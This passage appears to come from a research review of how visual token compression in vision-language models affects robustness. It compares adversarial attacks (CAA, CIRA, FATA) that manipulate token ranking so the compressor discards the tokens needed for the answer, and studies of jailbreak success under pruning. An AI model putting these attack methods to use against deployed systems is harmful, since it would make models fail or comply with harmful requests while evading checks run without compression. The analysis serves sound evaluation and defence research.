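| Bring back discarded tokens that support the answer | 33.4% |
| Remove selected tokens that do not support the answer | 28.0% |
| Both | 42.0% |

Which tokens survive therefore affects the answer, even when their number and content stay fixed. The experiment also extends the argument to VisionZip, which compresses the tokens before they reach the language model. However, Li and colleagues chose the tokens knowing the correct answer. Their 42.0% means that a better selection existed in those cases, but a compressor without the answer might not have found it.

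Ranking is one cause of failure on deliberately altered images, but damage to the tokens' content is probably another. Restoring discarded tokens raised the repair rate by 20.5 points when the attack had changed those tokens least, and by 10.3 points when it had changed them most.

### The Compression-Aware Attack

Random noise pushes out a needed token only by chance. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built the Compression-Aware Attack (CAA) to find out how bad the problem becomes when someone causes it deliberately. CAA alters only the regions that the model ranks as least important, so that their tokens carry little useful information but outrank the ones needed to answer. The uncompressed model can still answer from the important regions, which are unchanged. It kept 92% of its accuracy under this attack, compared with 77% when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues let the attack alter the whole image.

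They use three measures:

- Uncompressed retention is accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean images, both with all tokens.
- Compressed effectiveness is the share of accuracy that the attack destroys when compression is on, or 1 minus the same ratio for the compressed model.
- The compression sensitivity gap is the share of accuracy that survives the attack without compression, minus the share that survives with it.

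Since the share that survives with compression is 1 minus the effectiveness, the three measures are linked by an identity:

sensitivity gap = uncompressed retention + compressed effectiveness − 1

The gap is 1 if an attack makes the compressed model fail completely and doesn't affect the uncompressed one. It is 0 if the attack harms both in the same proportion, and negative if it harms the uncompressed model more.

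LLaVA's clean accuracy on POPE was 97.75% without compression and 88.42% when FastV kept a fifth of the tokens. Under CAA, accuracy was 91.96% without compression and 36.33% with it. Retention, the share of clean accuracy the uncompressed model kept, is 0.9196/0.9775 = 0.9408. Effectiveness, the share the compressed model lost, is 1 − 0.3633/0.8842 = 0.5891. The gap is 0.9408 + 0.5891 − 1 = 0.5299.

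At least about 42% of the questions are compression-specific failures, meaning that the model answered correctly on the clean image with and without compression but failed on the attacked image only with compression. This minimum can be calculated from average accuracies, although they don't identify the individual images. On attacked images, accuracy was 55.6 percentage points higher with all tokens than with compression, so at least 55.6% of the questions went from right to wrong when the compressor was on. Some of these may be questions that the model already got wrong on the clean image, which happened in 11.6% of cases with compression and 2.3% without. Subtracting both percentages in full leaves about 42%.

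### How large the effect is

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with three models (LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2.5-VL), three benchmarks (POPE, TextVQA and MME) and three compressors (FastV, SparseVLM and PyramidDrop). On average over these 27 combinations, CAA left the uncompressed models with 92.0% of their accuracy and destroyed 56.6% of the compressed models' accuracy. The average gap was 47.61%. (The identity would give 48.6%. A few of the published retention figures do not match the accuracies printed beside them.)

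Random noise of the same size produced an average gap of only 2.36%, with averages of about 5.5% on POPE and 0.8% on the other two benchmarks. The gap was below 1% in 18 of the 27 combinations. For LLaVA with FastV on TextVQA, noise did slightly more proportional damage without compression than with it. The noise experiment on POPE is therefore good evidence that ranking can cause errors, but poor evidence that compression makes models fragile to ordinary noise in general.

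CAA's results also support the ranking explanation. For LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL with FastV, the average gap was 58.4%. It fell only to 48.9% when Zhang, Zhang and colleagues left out the part of the attack that removes information from the promoted tokens, so moving the tokens up the ranking accounts for most of the effect.

The effect grows as compression gets stronger. The table gives the results for LLaVA on POPE with FastV, in per cent. Clean accuracy with all tokens was 97.8%.

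| Retention rate | Clean, compressed | Attacked, all tokens | Attacked, compressed | Sensitivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95.2 | 90.0 | 60.5 | 28.6 |
| 0.4 | 94.0 | 91.0 | 56.2 | 33.4 |
| 0.3 | 91.6 | 92.3 | 47.6 | 42.5 |
| 0.2 | 88.4 | 92.0 | 36.3 | 53.0 |
| 0.1 | 74.0 | 96.5 | 15.9 | 77.1 |

Even at a retention rate of 0.5, where compression lowers accuracy on clean images by less than three points, the attack removes more than a third of the compressed model's accuracy. The uncompressed model does best on the images prepared for the lowest rate, probably because the attacker has to promote fewer tokens when fewer are kept, and so can leave more of the image unchanged. For Qwen2.5-VL, the gap rises from 44.8% at a rate of 0.5 to 84.1% at 0.2, then dips to 81.6% at 0.1.

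### What the attack requires

These results are close to a worst case. The attacker has full access to the model and the compressor, and knows the layer where compression starts and the share of tokens kept there. The attack also uses the user's question, as Li and colleagues point out. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built a version for attackers without this access, and its average gap was smaller, about 30%.

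The changes to the image are also large. The bound of 32/255 is 16 times the one Zhang, Liu and colleagues used in their main CAGE experiments, although CAA applies it to only part of the image. Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues later tested CAA at much smaller bounds and with mostly different compressors. It caused compression-specific failures in 3.2% of eligible questions in Li and colleagues' tests and 15.7% in Yan and colleagues' tests.

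The uncompressed model is also vulnerable at 32/255. With all tokens kept, an ordinary attack with full access cut LLaVA's accuracy on POPE to 12.1%, lower than CAA achieved with compression at any rate in the table. An attacker with this much access therefore does not need the compressor to cause errors. Compression often weakened ordinary attacks. CAA's advantage is that it is harder to detect, since a check with all tokens would find little wrong with the image.

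Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also study only compressors that rank visual tokens by attention from the text, so their results do not cover DivPrune or VisionZip.

The three compressors they tested are among the weaker choices for heavy compression. FastV and SparseVLM trailed VisionZip on clean images in the comparison by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues. Song and colleagues found the same for PyramidDrop, which preserved 73.1% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's original performance with 64 tokens, against 94.0% for VisionZip. An operator who wanted to keep so few tokens would have good reason to avoid FastV and PyramidDrop even without attacks.

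## The case that the effect depends on which tokens are dropped

Some researchers argue that compression can raise or lower robustness, depending on which tokens the compressor drops. Li and colleagues interpret the existing research this way, and their repair experiment is consistent with it. Removing selected tokens that did not support the answer repaired more failures with a budget of 192 tokens (34.5%) than with 32 (20.1%), probably because a larger selection contains more tokens that the model is better off without.

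### Ordinary attacks after compression

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also tested the compressed model on images from their ordinary attack, which they had computed on the uncompressed model. The table shows their reported accuracies, in per cent, averaged over their 27 combinations of model, benchmark and compressor.

| | Clean images | Ordinary attack | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 87.8 | 25.6 | 80.2 |
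| Compressed | 73.9 | 27.8 | 31.9 |

The ordinary attack usually destroys a smaller share of the accuracy once the compressor is on, which makes the sensitivity gap negative. It is negative in 23 of the 27 combinations and averages about −8 percentage points. (These figures come from the published accuracies, because most of the gaps printed for FastV do not match them.)

As with conditional robust accuracy, part of this apparent protection comes from dividing by clean accuracy, which compression lowers. For LLaVA with SparseVLM on POPE, accuracy under attack is almost the same with all tokens (12.1%) as with compression (12.7%). The gap is still −6.4 points because compression lowers clean accuracy from 97.8% to 67.9%.

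Compression raises accuracy under attack in 14 of the 27 combinations. For Qwen2.5-VL with PyramidDrop on MME, accuracy under attack is 21.2% with all tokens and 37.2% with compression. Compression can also lower it, as it does for LLaVA-NeXT with SparseVLM on POPE, from 28.7% to 17.8%.

Some weakening is expected when a change computed for one configuration is used on another, and it is better evidence about the attack than about the model. The compressed models are still unsafe. They answer only 27.8% of the questions correctly under the weakened attack, fewer than under CAA, and an attacker who knew about the compressor could target it directly.

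The experiment also has no control in which the compressor drops the same number of tokens at random, so it cannot separate the effect of which tokens are dropped from the effect of how many are dropped.

### From wrong answers to harmful ones

Two studies from 2026 compare selection rules more directly, but they measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets around this training. Jailbreaks are easier when a language model also accepts images, because part of the request can be placed in an image.

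Both studies use MM-SafetyBench, which covers 13 risk scenarios, and FigStep, whose images contain harmful instructions written as text. Neither study depends on an attacker who knows about the compressor. Each keeps the images the same and changes only how their tokens are treated.

### Dropping the tokens that the text ignores

Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, propose a compressor that makes models refuse more often. (MLLM is another name for LVLM.) They observe that visual tokens never perfectly match the language model's representation of text. They hypothesize that the worst-matched tokens act as out-of-distribution inputs (unlike those the language model learned from) and make its answers unpredictable.

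To find these tokens, the method stops at a middle layer of the language model and looks at the second half of the text. Later text tokens can attend to everything before them, so they have had the most opportunity to absorb information from the image. The method averages each attention weight over the layer's attention heads and defines the distance of a visual token v from the text as

D(v) = min over t of −a(t, v)

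where a(t, v) is the average attention from text token t to visual token v. A visual token is therefore close to the text if at least one of those text tokens attends to it strongly. The compressor drops the tokens with the largest distances. Using the mean or the maximum in place of the minimum gave worse results.

The compressor drops the visual tokens that receive the least attention from the text, which is also roughly what FastV drops. "Out-of-distribution" is an interpretation of this rule. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that attention is only a proxy. As a check, they measured the visual tokens' cosine similarity with the average text token and found that the dropped tokens were less similar to it than the ones that stayed.

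The main difference from FastV is the depth at which tokens are pruned. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL, pruning improved refusals most between about layers 13 and 17. The token counts in the efficiency test match a schedule that drops a quarter of the original 576 tokens after each of layers 13, 15 and 17, leaving 144 for the last 11 layers. The counts for FastV match a schedule that drops a quarter of the tokens once, after layer 2.

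Gu and colleagues compared their method with FastV, PyramidDrop, average pooling (which averages neighbouring tokens) and VTW (which removes all visual tokens partway through the model). The table shows the percentage of Qwen2.5-VL's outputs that were harmless. SafeBench is their name for the FigStep questions, and HADES is another set of harmful requests with images.

| | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
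|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | 20.3 | 60.8 | 38.9 | 40.0 |
| FastV | 3.5 | 72.6 | 43.3 | 39.8 |
| PyramidDrop | 7.5 | 67.6 | 42.4 | 39.1 |
| Average pooling | 16.5 | 61.5 | 39.8 | 39.3 |
| VTW | 9.8 | 45.4 | 40.9 | 32.0 |
| Gu and colleagues' method | 34.0 | 72.3 | 44.0 | 50.1 |

Gu and colleagues' main result is a 13.29-point rise in the average refusal rate, from 20.4% to 33.7%. They also write that the other compressors have little effect or make the model less safe. This is true on average, but the averages combine large effects in opposite directions. FastV makes Qwen2.5-VL much less safe on SafeBench but safer on the other two benchmarks, where it does about as well as the new method, so nearly all of the new method's advantage over FastV comes from SafeBench.

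On LLaVA-OneVision, the other model tested, the new method raised the share of harmless outputs from 26.1% to 32.8%. Average pooling, which doesn't select tokens, reached 31.9%, so careful selection added little on this model.

The best evidence that the choice of tokens matters comes from a control experiment by Gu and colleagues. They dropped the tokens with the largest distances, the tokens with the smallest distances, or a random set. Dropping the tokens with the largest distances improved robustness on both jailbreak and hallucination benchmarks, dropping those with the smallest damaged it badly, and random pruning came in between.

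Some of the improvement depends on tuning. Gu and colleagues chose the best layer and pruning rate for each benchmark on 30% of its questions and tested on the rest. When they then fixed the layer at 14 for all benchmarks, the refusal rate on SafeBench was 30.5%, close to the 31.5% with the tuned layer and above the 19.0% without compression. On MM-SafetyBench, the fixed layer gave a refusal rate of 35.6%, only 1.9 points above the uncompressed model and below FastV's 38.2%.

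They also tested an older Qwen model on images altered by projected gradient descent. At a bound of 32/255, the refusal rate rose from 91.4% without compression to 98.1% with it. These images were a weak test because the uncompressed model already refused most of the requests.

### Fewer invented objects, but worse reading

Gu and colleagues measured hallucinations, which are claims about an image that the image does not support. They used CHAIR, which checks captions for objects that are not in the picture, and HallusionBench, which tests a model with misleading questions and images. For Qwen2.5-VL, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 23.4% to 15.4%, while HallusionBench accuracy rose only from 59.7% to 60.5%. For LLaVA-OneVision, that share fell from 28.6% to 25.4%, but HallusionBench accuracy also fell, by about one percentage point.

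All the compressors lowered the CHAIR score on Qwen2.5-VL. VTW lowered it most, to 14.6%, but its HallusionBench accuracy dropped by 16 points. A model can evidently invent fewer objects while understanding images less well, perhaps because its captions mention fewer objects overall.

The new method left Qwen2.5-VL's scores on MME almost unchanged but lowered its score on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, from 861 to 753. The harmful requests in SafeBench are also text in images, so a model that reads less well may give a harmless answer because it missed the request. The rise in refusals suggests that poor reading does not fully explain the harmless answers, but the refusal count relies on phrases such as "I am sorry", which a model might also use when it cannot read something.

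The two measures do not always match. Without compression, LLaVA-OneVision had a refusal rate of 16.4% on SafeBench, but only 13.6% of its outputs counted as harmless, so some answers that contained an apology must have counted as harmful.

### Dropping the background

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion about most existing compressors. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K, which combines jailbreaks written for text-only models with images. They divide compressors into three classes:

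- Text-guided pruning keeps the tokens most relevant to the user's words.
- Vision-centric pruning selects tokens from information within the image.
- Query-based compression condenses the whole image into a few vectors, using queries that the model learned in training.

The table shows the average attack success rate (the share of harmful requests the model complied with) and utility (the average score on four ordinary benchmarks), both as percentages.

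| Compression | Pruning rate | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 54.0 | 64.5 |
| Random pruning | 75 | 52.7 | 63.0 |
| Text-guided (TRIM, FitPrune, SparseVLM) | 75 | 62.3 to 63.1 | 61.8 to 64.3 |
| Vision-centric (HiPrune, PruMerge, FasterVLM) | 75 | 59.8 to 63.2 | 61.1 to 64.3 |
| Query-based, LLaVA-MQT | 99.3 | 46.8 | 57.5 |
| Query-based, LLaVA-Mini | 99.8 | 32.0 | 64.6 |

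All six text-guided and vision-centric methods made the model comply more often, while random pruning did not. All seven methods dropped the same share of tokens, so this is strong evidence that the selection rule caused the increase. Wang and colleagues single out text-guided pruning as the worst class on average, but its average is only about one point higher, and FasterVLM, a vision-centric method, had the highest rate of all.

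The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. For the five methods with separate figures, attack success rose by 6.5 to 12.7 points on MM-SafetyBench (from 59.4%), by 5.6 to 11.4 on FigStep (from 51.6%) and by 1.8 to 7.9 on JailBreakV (from 51.1%). The increase is probably smallest on JailBreakV because much of the attack is in the text, which the compressor does not change.

The query-based results are harder to interpret. LLaVA-Mini, which passes about one visual token to the language model, is safer and slightly more capable than LLaVA-1.5. But it was trained separately, so its training may account for some or all of the difference. LLaVA-MQT also complies less often, but it loses seven points of utility.

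### How losing the background could weaken refusals

Wang and colleagues explain the increase by what they call Pruning-Induced Malicious Amplification. Attention weights always add up to 1, so when a compressor removes some tokens, the remaining ones share the attention that those tokens would have received. Compressors mostly remove background and keep prominent objects or text, which in a jailbreak image often carry the harmful meaning. If S is the total weight of the harmful tokens before normalisation and N that of the harmless ones, the harmful share of visual attention is

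ρ = S / (S + N)

Suppose the harmful weight S is 2 and the harmless weight N is 6, so the harmful share is 25%. A compressor that removes three quarters of the harmless weight and none of the harmful weight leaves S at 2 and N at 1.5, which raises the share to 57%. Random pruning that removes three quarters of both leaves S at 0.5 and N at 1.5 on average, so the share stays at about 25%.

This failure occurs while the compressor keeps the tokens its designers intended. Unlike the failures that CAA causes, it does not require an unstable ranking.

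To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues removed either the foreground or the background from MM-SafetyBench images. Removing the background raised attack success from 59.4% to 65.9% and hardly changed accuracy on ScienceQA, a benchmark of science questions. When they removed the foreground, attack success fell to 50.0% and accuracy fell by four points. These results support the idea that background tokens help the model refuse, but they don't establish that the tokens do so through attention.

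They also directly varied how concentrated attention was in a model compressed with TRIM. Attack success rose from 58% to 65% as attention became more concentrated. This is closer to a causal test, but accuracy on ScienceQA varied between 60% and 69% across the settings, so evenly spread attention may have reduced harmful answers partly by making the model less capable.

A comparison of compressors gives weaker support for this case. Attention is more concentrated under all six text-guided and vision-centric methods than under random pruning or no compression. But among those six, concentration predicts attack success poorly. Attacks succeed most often against FasterVLM, for example, though its attention is the second most evenly spread of the six.

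Attack success falls much further when pruning is very heavy. On MM-SafetyBench, random pruning lowered it from 59.4% to 55.6% when 80% of the tokens were removed, to 43.7% at 95% and to 34.9% at 99%. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall at extreme rates to lost information, because usefulness collapses there too. A low attack success rate can therefore mean either that the model has become safer or that it can no longer understand the request. Their defence, Safety-Aware Pruning, aims to make the model safer by restoring some background tokens.

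### Whether the two studies conflict

The titles suggest a flat contradiction, but the experiments share neither a model nor a compressor, apart from random pruning.

| | Gu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini |
| Existing compressors | FastV, PyramidDrop, average pooling, VTW | Three text-guided, three vision-centric, two query-based |
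| Benchmarks | FigStep questions (SafeBench), HADES, MM-SafetyBench | FigStep, MM-SafetyBench, JailBreakV-28K |
| Judges | Keywords for refusals; GPT-5 mini and templates for harmless outputs | GPT-4o-mini, with a keyword check first on FigStep; Llama Guard on JailBreakV |

The two studies agree in part on FigStep. In both, most existing compressors made models less safe, although FastV and average pooling made LLaVA-OneVision somewhat safer. Their results on MM-SafetyBench conflict. Wang and colleagues found higher attack success with every text-guided or vision-centric method for which they give separate figures, while Gu and colleagues found more refusals with every compressor on both models. The teams used different judges, which could explain why their absolute scores differ. That is less likely to explain why the scores changed in opposite directions, because each team used the same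 judge throughout.

The explanations also conflict. Gu and colleagues regard visual tokens that receive little attention from the text as noise that undermines refusals, whereas Wang and colleagues hold that low-ranked background tokens protect the model. Many tokens fall into both groups, and the two explanations cannot both be right about them at the same layer.

The depth at which tokens are dropped may reconcile these findings. A compressor that acts early removes the background before the text tokens have drawn any information from it, while pruning after layer 13 allows the background to influence the answer first. Late pruning by text attention may also concentrate attention very little, because the remaining tokens gain only as much attention at that layer as the dropped ones held, and Gu and colleagues drop the tokens that hold least. FastV's poor result on SafeBench with Qwen2.5-VL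 fits this account, but its better results on HADES and MM-SafetyBench do not.

An experiment to settle whether the effect depends on which tokens are dropped would run the same selection rules on LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. It would drop equal numbers of tokens before the language model, after layer 2 or in the middle layers, with random pruning at each point as a control. One judge would sort all the answers into refusals, harmful answers and misunderstandings. Harmless instructions in the same format would test whether the model could still read the image.

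If dropping low-attention tokens in early layers increased harmful answers and dropping them in late layers reduced them, the depth at which tokens are dropped would explain the disagreement. If LLaVA-1.5 became less safe and Qwen2.5-VL safer at every depth, the cause would be a difference between the models. If harmful answers became rarer only where the model also failed to follow harmless instructions, the improvement reported by Gu and colleagues would mostly reflect that the model reads instructions less well.

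## Which failures can be blamed on compression

When a compressed model answers wrongly on an attacked image, the compressor may not be the cause, because many attacked images mislead the model just as well when it has every token. Robust accuracy does not separate these errors from the ones compression causes, so it cannot settle the first point on which researchers disagree, which is how much of the damage comes from the compressor and how much from the underlying model.

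### The paired test

To count compression-specific failures, Li and colleagues run every image through the model twice, with the compressor off and on. They first discard the questions that the model gets wrong on the clean image in either mode, which removes the errors that compression causes without any attack. The compression-specific failure rate is

F / E

where E is the number of remaining questions and F the number of failures among them. Yan and colleagues count the same failures but also leave out the questions that the attack already breaks with all tokens. If B is the number of those, their conditional blinding rate is

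F / (E − B)

The counts below are invented. Each of two systems answers 100 questions correctly on clean images, both with and without compression, and is then attacked.

| Answers on the attacked images | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right with all tokens and after compression | 55 | 55 |
| Right with all tokens, wrong after compression | 5 | 30 |
| Wrong with all tokens, right after compression | 5 | 5 |
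| Wrong both ways | 35 | 10 |

Both compressed systems answer 60 of the 100 questions correctly, so they have the same robust accuracy. The compression-specific failure rate is 5% for System A and 30% for System B, and the conditional blinding rates are 8% (5/60) and 35% (30/85). Turning the compressor off would raise System B's accuracy under this attack from 60% to 85%. It would not improve System A's accuracy, so that system's operator should work on the model itself.

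The paired test counts the answers that compression makes wrong but not those it corrects. System A's compressor makes five correct answers wrong and corrects five others, so it does no net harm, yet its failure rate is 5%. Any two versions of a model will disagree on some borderline images, so a failure rate of a few per cent is weak evidence against a compressor unless the evaluator also reports the corrected answers, which neither team does.

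The test can also understate how many failures compression causes. If an attack makes the model fail on an image both with and without compression, the failure counts against the model, even where compression would have been enough to cause the error. When an attack is strong against the full model, few correct answers remain that compression could turn into errors.

### Exchanging the kept tokens

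The paired test can show that a failure would not have happened without the compressor, but not what the compressor did wrong. The exchange experiment by Li and colleagues gives some evidence about the cause. Swapping 7.5% of VisionZip's kept tokens for discarded ones repaired 42.0% of the failures when the correct answer guided the choice of tokens, and 17.4% when the tokens were chosen at random.

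The exchange replaces only two tokens at a budget of 32 and 12 at a budget of 192. The result for random exchanges is an average over 40 different exchanges per case, so luck can hardly explain the 24.6-point difference. This is the best evidence so far that token selection can decide whether a compressed model answers an attacked image correctly.

The guide is an oracle, though, because Li and colleagues used the reference answer to calculate how strongly each token pushes the model towards it. Such a guide might also repair errors that no attack caused, such as those the compressed model makes on clean images, but they did not test this. The 42.0% therefore does not show how often the attack had caused compression to discard the tokens that the exchange restored.

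The way the cases were chosen probably also makes them easier to repair. Many must be borderline, because each image comes from the point where the compressed model first failed. That would explain why randomly exchanging a few tokens repairs about one in six.

Li and colleagues also used a more generous count, in which they tried several exchange sizes up to 15% and accepted a repair at any of them. Even then, the guided exchange repaired only 53.4% of the failures and the random one 31.0%. In the other cases, the attack may have damaged the tokens' content, or the answer may have needed more tokens than the exchange replaced. Compression can also disturb the tokens' spatial arrangement and the distribution of attention, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not separate these effects.

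### CIRA

Ordinary attacks such as VEAttack cause few compression-specific failures, so Li and colleagues built the Compression-Induced Risk Attack (CIRA) to cause them. CIRA needs access only to the encoder. It is designed to reverse the encoder's ranking of the tokens, so that a compressor discards the ones it would have kept. It is also designed to leave the content of those tokens intact, so that the uncompressed model can still use it.

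The CIRA evaluation used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a perturbation bound of 4/255, and 1,000 questions each from POPE, TextVQA and MME. Each altered image was tested, without further changes, on four compressors at budgets of 32, 64, 128 and 192 tokens. The first row of the table gives the percentage of correct answers that each attack made wrong when the model kept all visual tokens. The other rows give the percentage of compression-specific failures, averaged over benchmarks and budgets.

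| | VEAttack | CAGE | CAA | CIRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with all tokens | 46.0 | 50.2 | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| VisionZip | 5.1 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 18.2 |
| VisPruner | 4.6 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 15.0 |
| PruMerge | 5.9 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 32.0 |
| FastV | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 16.2 |
| Mean of the four compressors | 5.5 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 20.4 |

CIRA's mean failure rate is 20.35%, but it breaks only 6.92% of answers when the model keeps all its visual tokens, so an evaluator who tested only the uncompressed model would find these images nearly harmless. The failure rate rises from 12.0% at a budget of 192 tokens to 28.8% at 32, although the two figures cover somewhat different questions because fewer clean images pass the entry condition at 32.

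VEAttack and CAGE both break about half of the answers before compression is applied, so those answers cannot be counted as failures caused by compression. The low rates for these attacks therefore do not show that compressed models resist them.

Plain accuracy gives a more cautious estimate of the harm CIRA does to an operator. Averaged over the three benchmarks, CIRA lowers LLaVA's accuracy by 2.4 points with all tokens and by 11.2 points with compression. The difference of nearly nine points is large enough to matter, but it is less than half the headline failure rate. One reason is that the failure rate leaves out questions the model could not answer before the attack. Another is that some altered images turn wrong answers into right ones. With all tokens on POPE, CIRA turns right answers into wrong ones on about 4.2% of all questions, yet accuracy falls only from 84.6% to 82.6%, so it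 must also correct about 2.2%. The same thing presumably happens after compression.

Li and colleagues also tested the attack on VisionZip with each half removed in turn. Without the half that reorders the tokens, the failure rate fell from 18.2% to 3.7%. Without the half that protects the tokens' content, the failure rate fell only to 17.0%, but the attack's success rate when the model kept all its tokens rose from 6.9% to 23.1%. The reordering evidently causes the failures, while the protection keeps the uncompressed model working.

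Li and colleagues propose a defence that changes only how VisionZip selects tokens. Unlike the oracle, it does not use the answer, and it still cuts CIRA's failure rate to 3.4%. This is good reason to blame VisionZip's failures on its token selection.

The mechanism is less certain for FastV. FastV ranks tokens by attention inside the language model, which CIRA does not use, and Li and colleagues measured the reordering only in the encoder. FastV's 16.2% is still attributable to compression under the paired test, but CIRA's changes in the encoder could alter FastV's token selection in more than one way.

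### FATA

Yan and colleagues developed a similar attack, the Feature-Aware Token Attack (FATA). It reduces the encoder's attention to the tokens that matter most in the clean image while keeping their content close to the original. Like CIRA, it needs only the encoder when used against LLaVA. Five of the six people who developed FATA also worked on CIRA, but neither paper compares the two attacks.

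The tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B used the same bound of 2/255 and the same 4,000 image-dependent questions as the team's test of CAGE. For each combination of benchmark and compressor, Yan and colleagues chose the smallest budget that kept at least 80% of the accuracy on clean images. That budget was 64 tokens for nine of the sixteen combinations and 32 for the other seven.

| Attack | Full-token accuracy retained | Conditional blinding rate |
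|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 36.6% | 43.1% |
| FATA, attention part only | 66.7% | 32.9% |
| FATA | 96.3% | 22.1% |
| CAA | 89.8% | 15.7% |
| FATA, content part only | 98.5% | 14.5% |

CAGE has the highest conditional rate largely because so few questions remain in its denominator. Even when the model keeps all its tokens, CAGE breaks 64.5% of the correct answers, against 5.3% for FATA. Multiplying each attack's conditional rate by the share of answers that survive gives unconditional rates of roughly 15% for CAGE and 21% for FATA, which reverses their order. The conditional rates are also measured on different questions, since different answers survive each attack.

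The last row of the table shows a version of FATA that starts from a small random change and only tries to preserve the content of the most important tokens, without trying to change the ranking. It still produces a conditional blinding rate of 14.5%, compared with 22.1% for the full attack, so the part that targets attention adds only 7.6 points. In some of the sixteen combinations, adding that part lowered the rate. Much of the 22.1% may therefore come from answers that were already fragile under compression and that almost any small change would overturn.

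That fragility is still a property of the compressed model, since the same changes hardly affect full-token inference. But it doesn't show that an attack on token selection succeeded. Testing random noise at the same bound would have helped to distinguish the two, but neither Li and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues include it in their comparison of failure rates.

The accuracy figures also suggest a smaller effect here. FATA lowers accuracy by 3.5 points with all tokens, 5.5 with 192, 9.3 with 64 and 15.6 with 16. The loss grows as fewer tokens are kept, but compression to 64 tokens adds only about six points.

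The way Yan and colleagues ran the compressors raises a further doubt. A deployed VisionZip with a budget of 64 passes 64 tokens to the language model. In their tests, the compressor chose or merged the tokens, and a further step then refilled all 576 positions, giving each a copy of the chosen token that most resembled its original. The language model therefore received a full-length sequence with many repeats. A token that resembled a large stretch of background could appear dozens of times and receive more attention as a result. The discarded tokens also kept some influence, because their content determined which copy replaced them. This procedure tests whether the chosen tokens hold enough information, but it does not exactly reproduce a deployed compressor, and the difference could raise or lower the failure rate.

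PruMerge does worst in both papers. On TextVQA with 192 tokens, FATA lowers its accuracy by 24 points, from 84.5% to 60.4%, and lowers the other three compressors' accuracy by five to seven points. CIRA's failure rate is also about twice as high for PruMerge as for the others. VisionZip merges tokens too but does much better, so merging alone cannot explain PruMerge's results.

### Why CAA looks strong in one paper and weak in another

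CAA is the most disputed case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues present it as proof that compression itself creates severe failures, but in the two later papers it performs worse than the new attacks.

| | Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation bound | 32/255 | 4/255 | 2/255 |
| Compressors | FastV, SparseVLM, PyramidDrop | VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge, FastV | VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge, FlowCut |
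| Share of tokens kept | 20% | 6% to 33% | 6% or 11% |
| Questions | Dependent on the image | Random sample | Dependent on the image |
| Measure | Sensitivity gap | F / E | F / (E − B) |
| Mean result for CAA | 47.6% | 3.2% | 15.7% |

The three measures differ, but not by enough to explain these results. In the invented System B, the compression-specific failure rate is 30%, the conditional blinding rate 35% and the sensitivity gap 25%.

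One pair of tests is similar enough to compare directly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues ran CAA on LLaVA with POPE questions, with FastV keeping 20% of the tokens after layer 2. Li and colleagues did the same but kept 128 tokens, or 22%. Both attacks had access to the question and the language model. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' published accuracies imply a compression-specific failure rate of at least 48%, while Li and colleagues measured a rate of 2.9%.

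The results differ by a factor of 16, and neither the compressor nor the denominator can explain this because both are now the same. The choice of questions explains part of the gap, because lucky guesses hide many failures on ordinary yes-or-no questions but few on those that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues selected. However, that could account for only about a factor of two.

Another possible cause is the attacker's knowledge of the compressor's settings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues prepared each image for the retention rate the compressor would use, while Li and colleagues used one image for every compressor and budget. A mismatch weakens CAA, but not to that extent. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues aimed the attack at layer 8 but the compressor acted at layer 2, the sensitivity gap fell from 69.9% to 41.1%.

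The most likely explanation is therefore the bound, which was eight times larger in the original tests. CAA has to raise the lowest-ranked tokens above the important ones, which is hard to do with small changes. The second team may also have implemented the attack differently. But small bounds do not rule out compression-specific failures in general. When Li and colleagues varied the bound from 2/255 to 8/255 on POPE with VisionZip, CIRA's average failure rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

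The 15.7% that Yan and colleagues report for CAA looks odd beside this, since they used an even smaller bound. CAA also acts within the language model, which none of the compressors they tested uses. Their detailed results suggest that the figure does not reflect a successful attack on compression. In 10 of the 16 combinations, accuracy under CAA was higher with 192 tokens than with all of them, the opposite of the attack's aim. Two other combinations had unusually low accuracy. On the open-ended VQA-v2 questions, it was 56.2% with VisionZip and between 83% and 85% with the other three compressors. PruMerge has a similar outlier on the multiple-choice version. These two results may have raised the 15.7% average considerably.

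The two re-tests agree better when CAA is compared with another attack from the same test. Li and colleagues measured 2.8% for CAA with VisionZip, slightly below the 3.7% for the version of CIRA that does not reorder tokens. Yan and colleagues measured 15.7% for CAA, slightly above the 14.5% for the version of FATA that does not target attention. In both tests, CAA at a small bound did about as much as an attack that does not target the ranking.

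The starting levels of 3.7% and 14.5% still differ by a factor of four. Smaller budgets explain some of this, but even at 32 tokens the version of CIRA without reordering stays between 5% and 6.5%. The rest could come from the selected questions, the stricter denominator, the random starting change or the refilled sequence. Evaluators should therefore not compare failure rates between the two papers.

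### What would settle the matter

An independent team would need to run CAA, CIRA and FATA on the same questions, at bounds of 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 32/255. The team should leave the compressors unmodified, so that a budget of 64 sends 64 tokens to the language model. It should prepare CAA's images separately for each compressor and budget, because CAA is designed for an attacker with that access. If CAA's failure rate with FastV rose from about 3% to nearly 50% as the bound increased, the two papers would be describing the same attack at different strengths.

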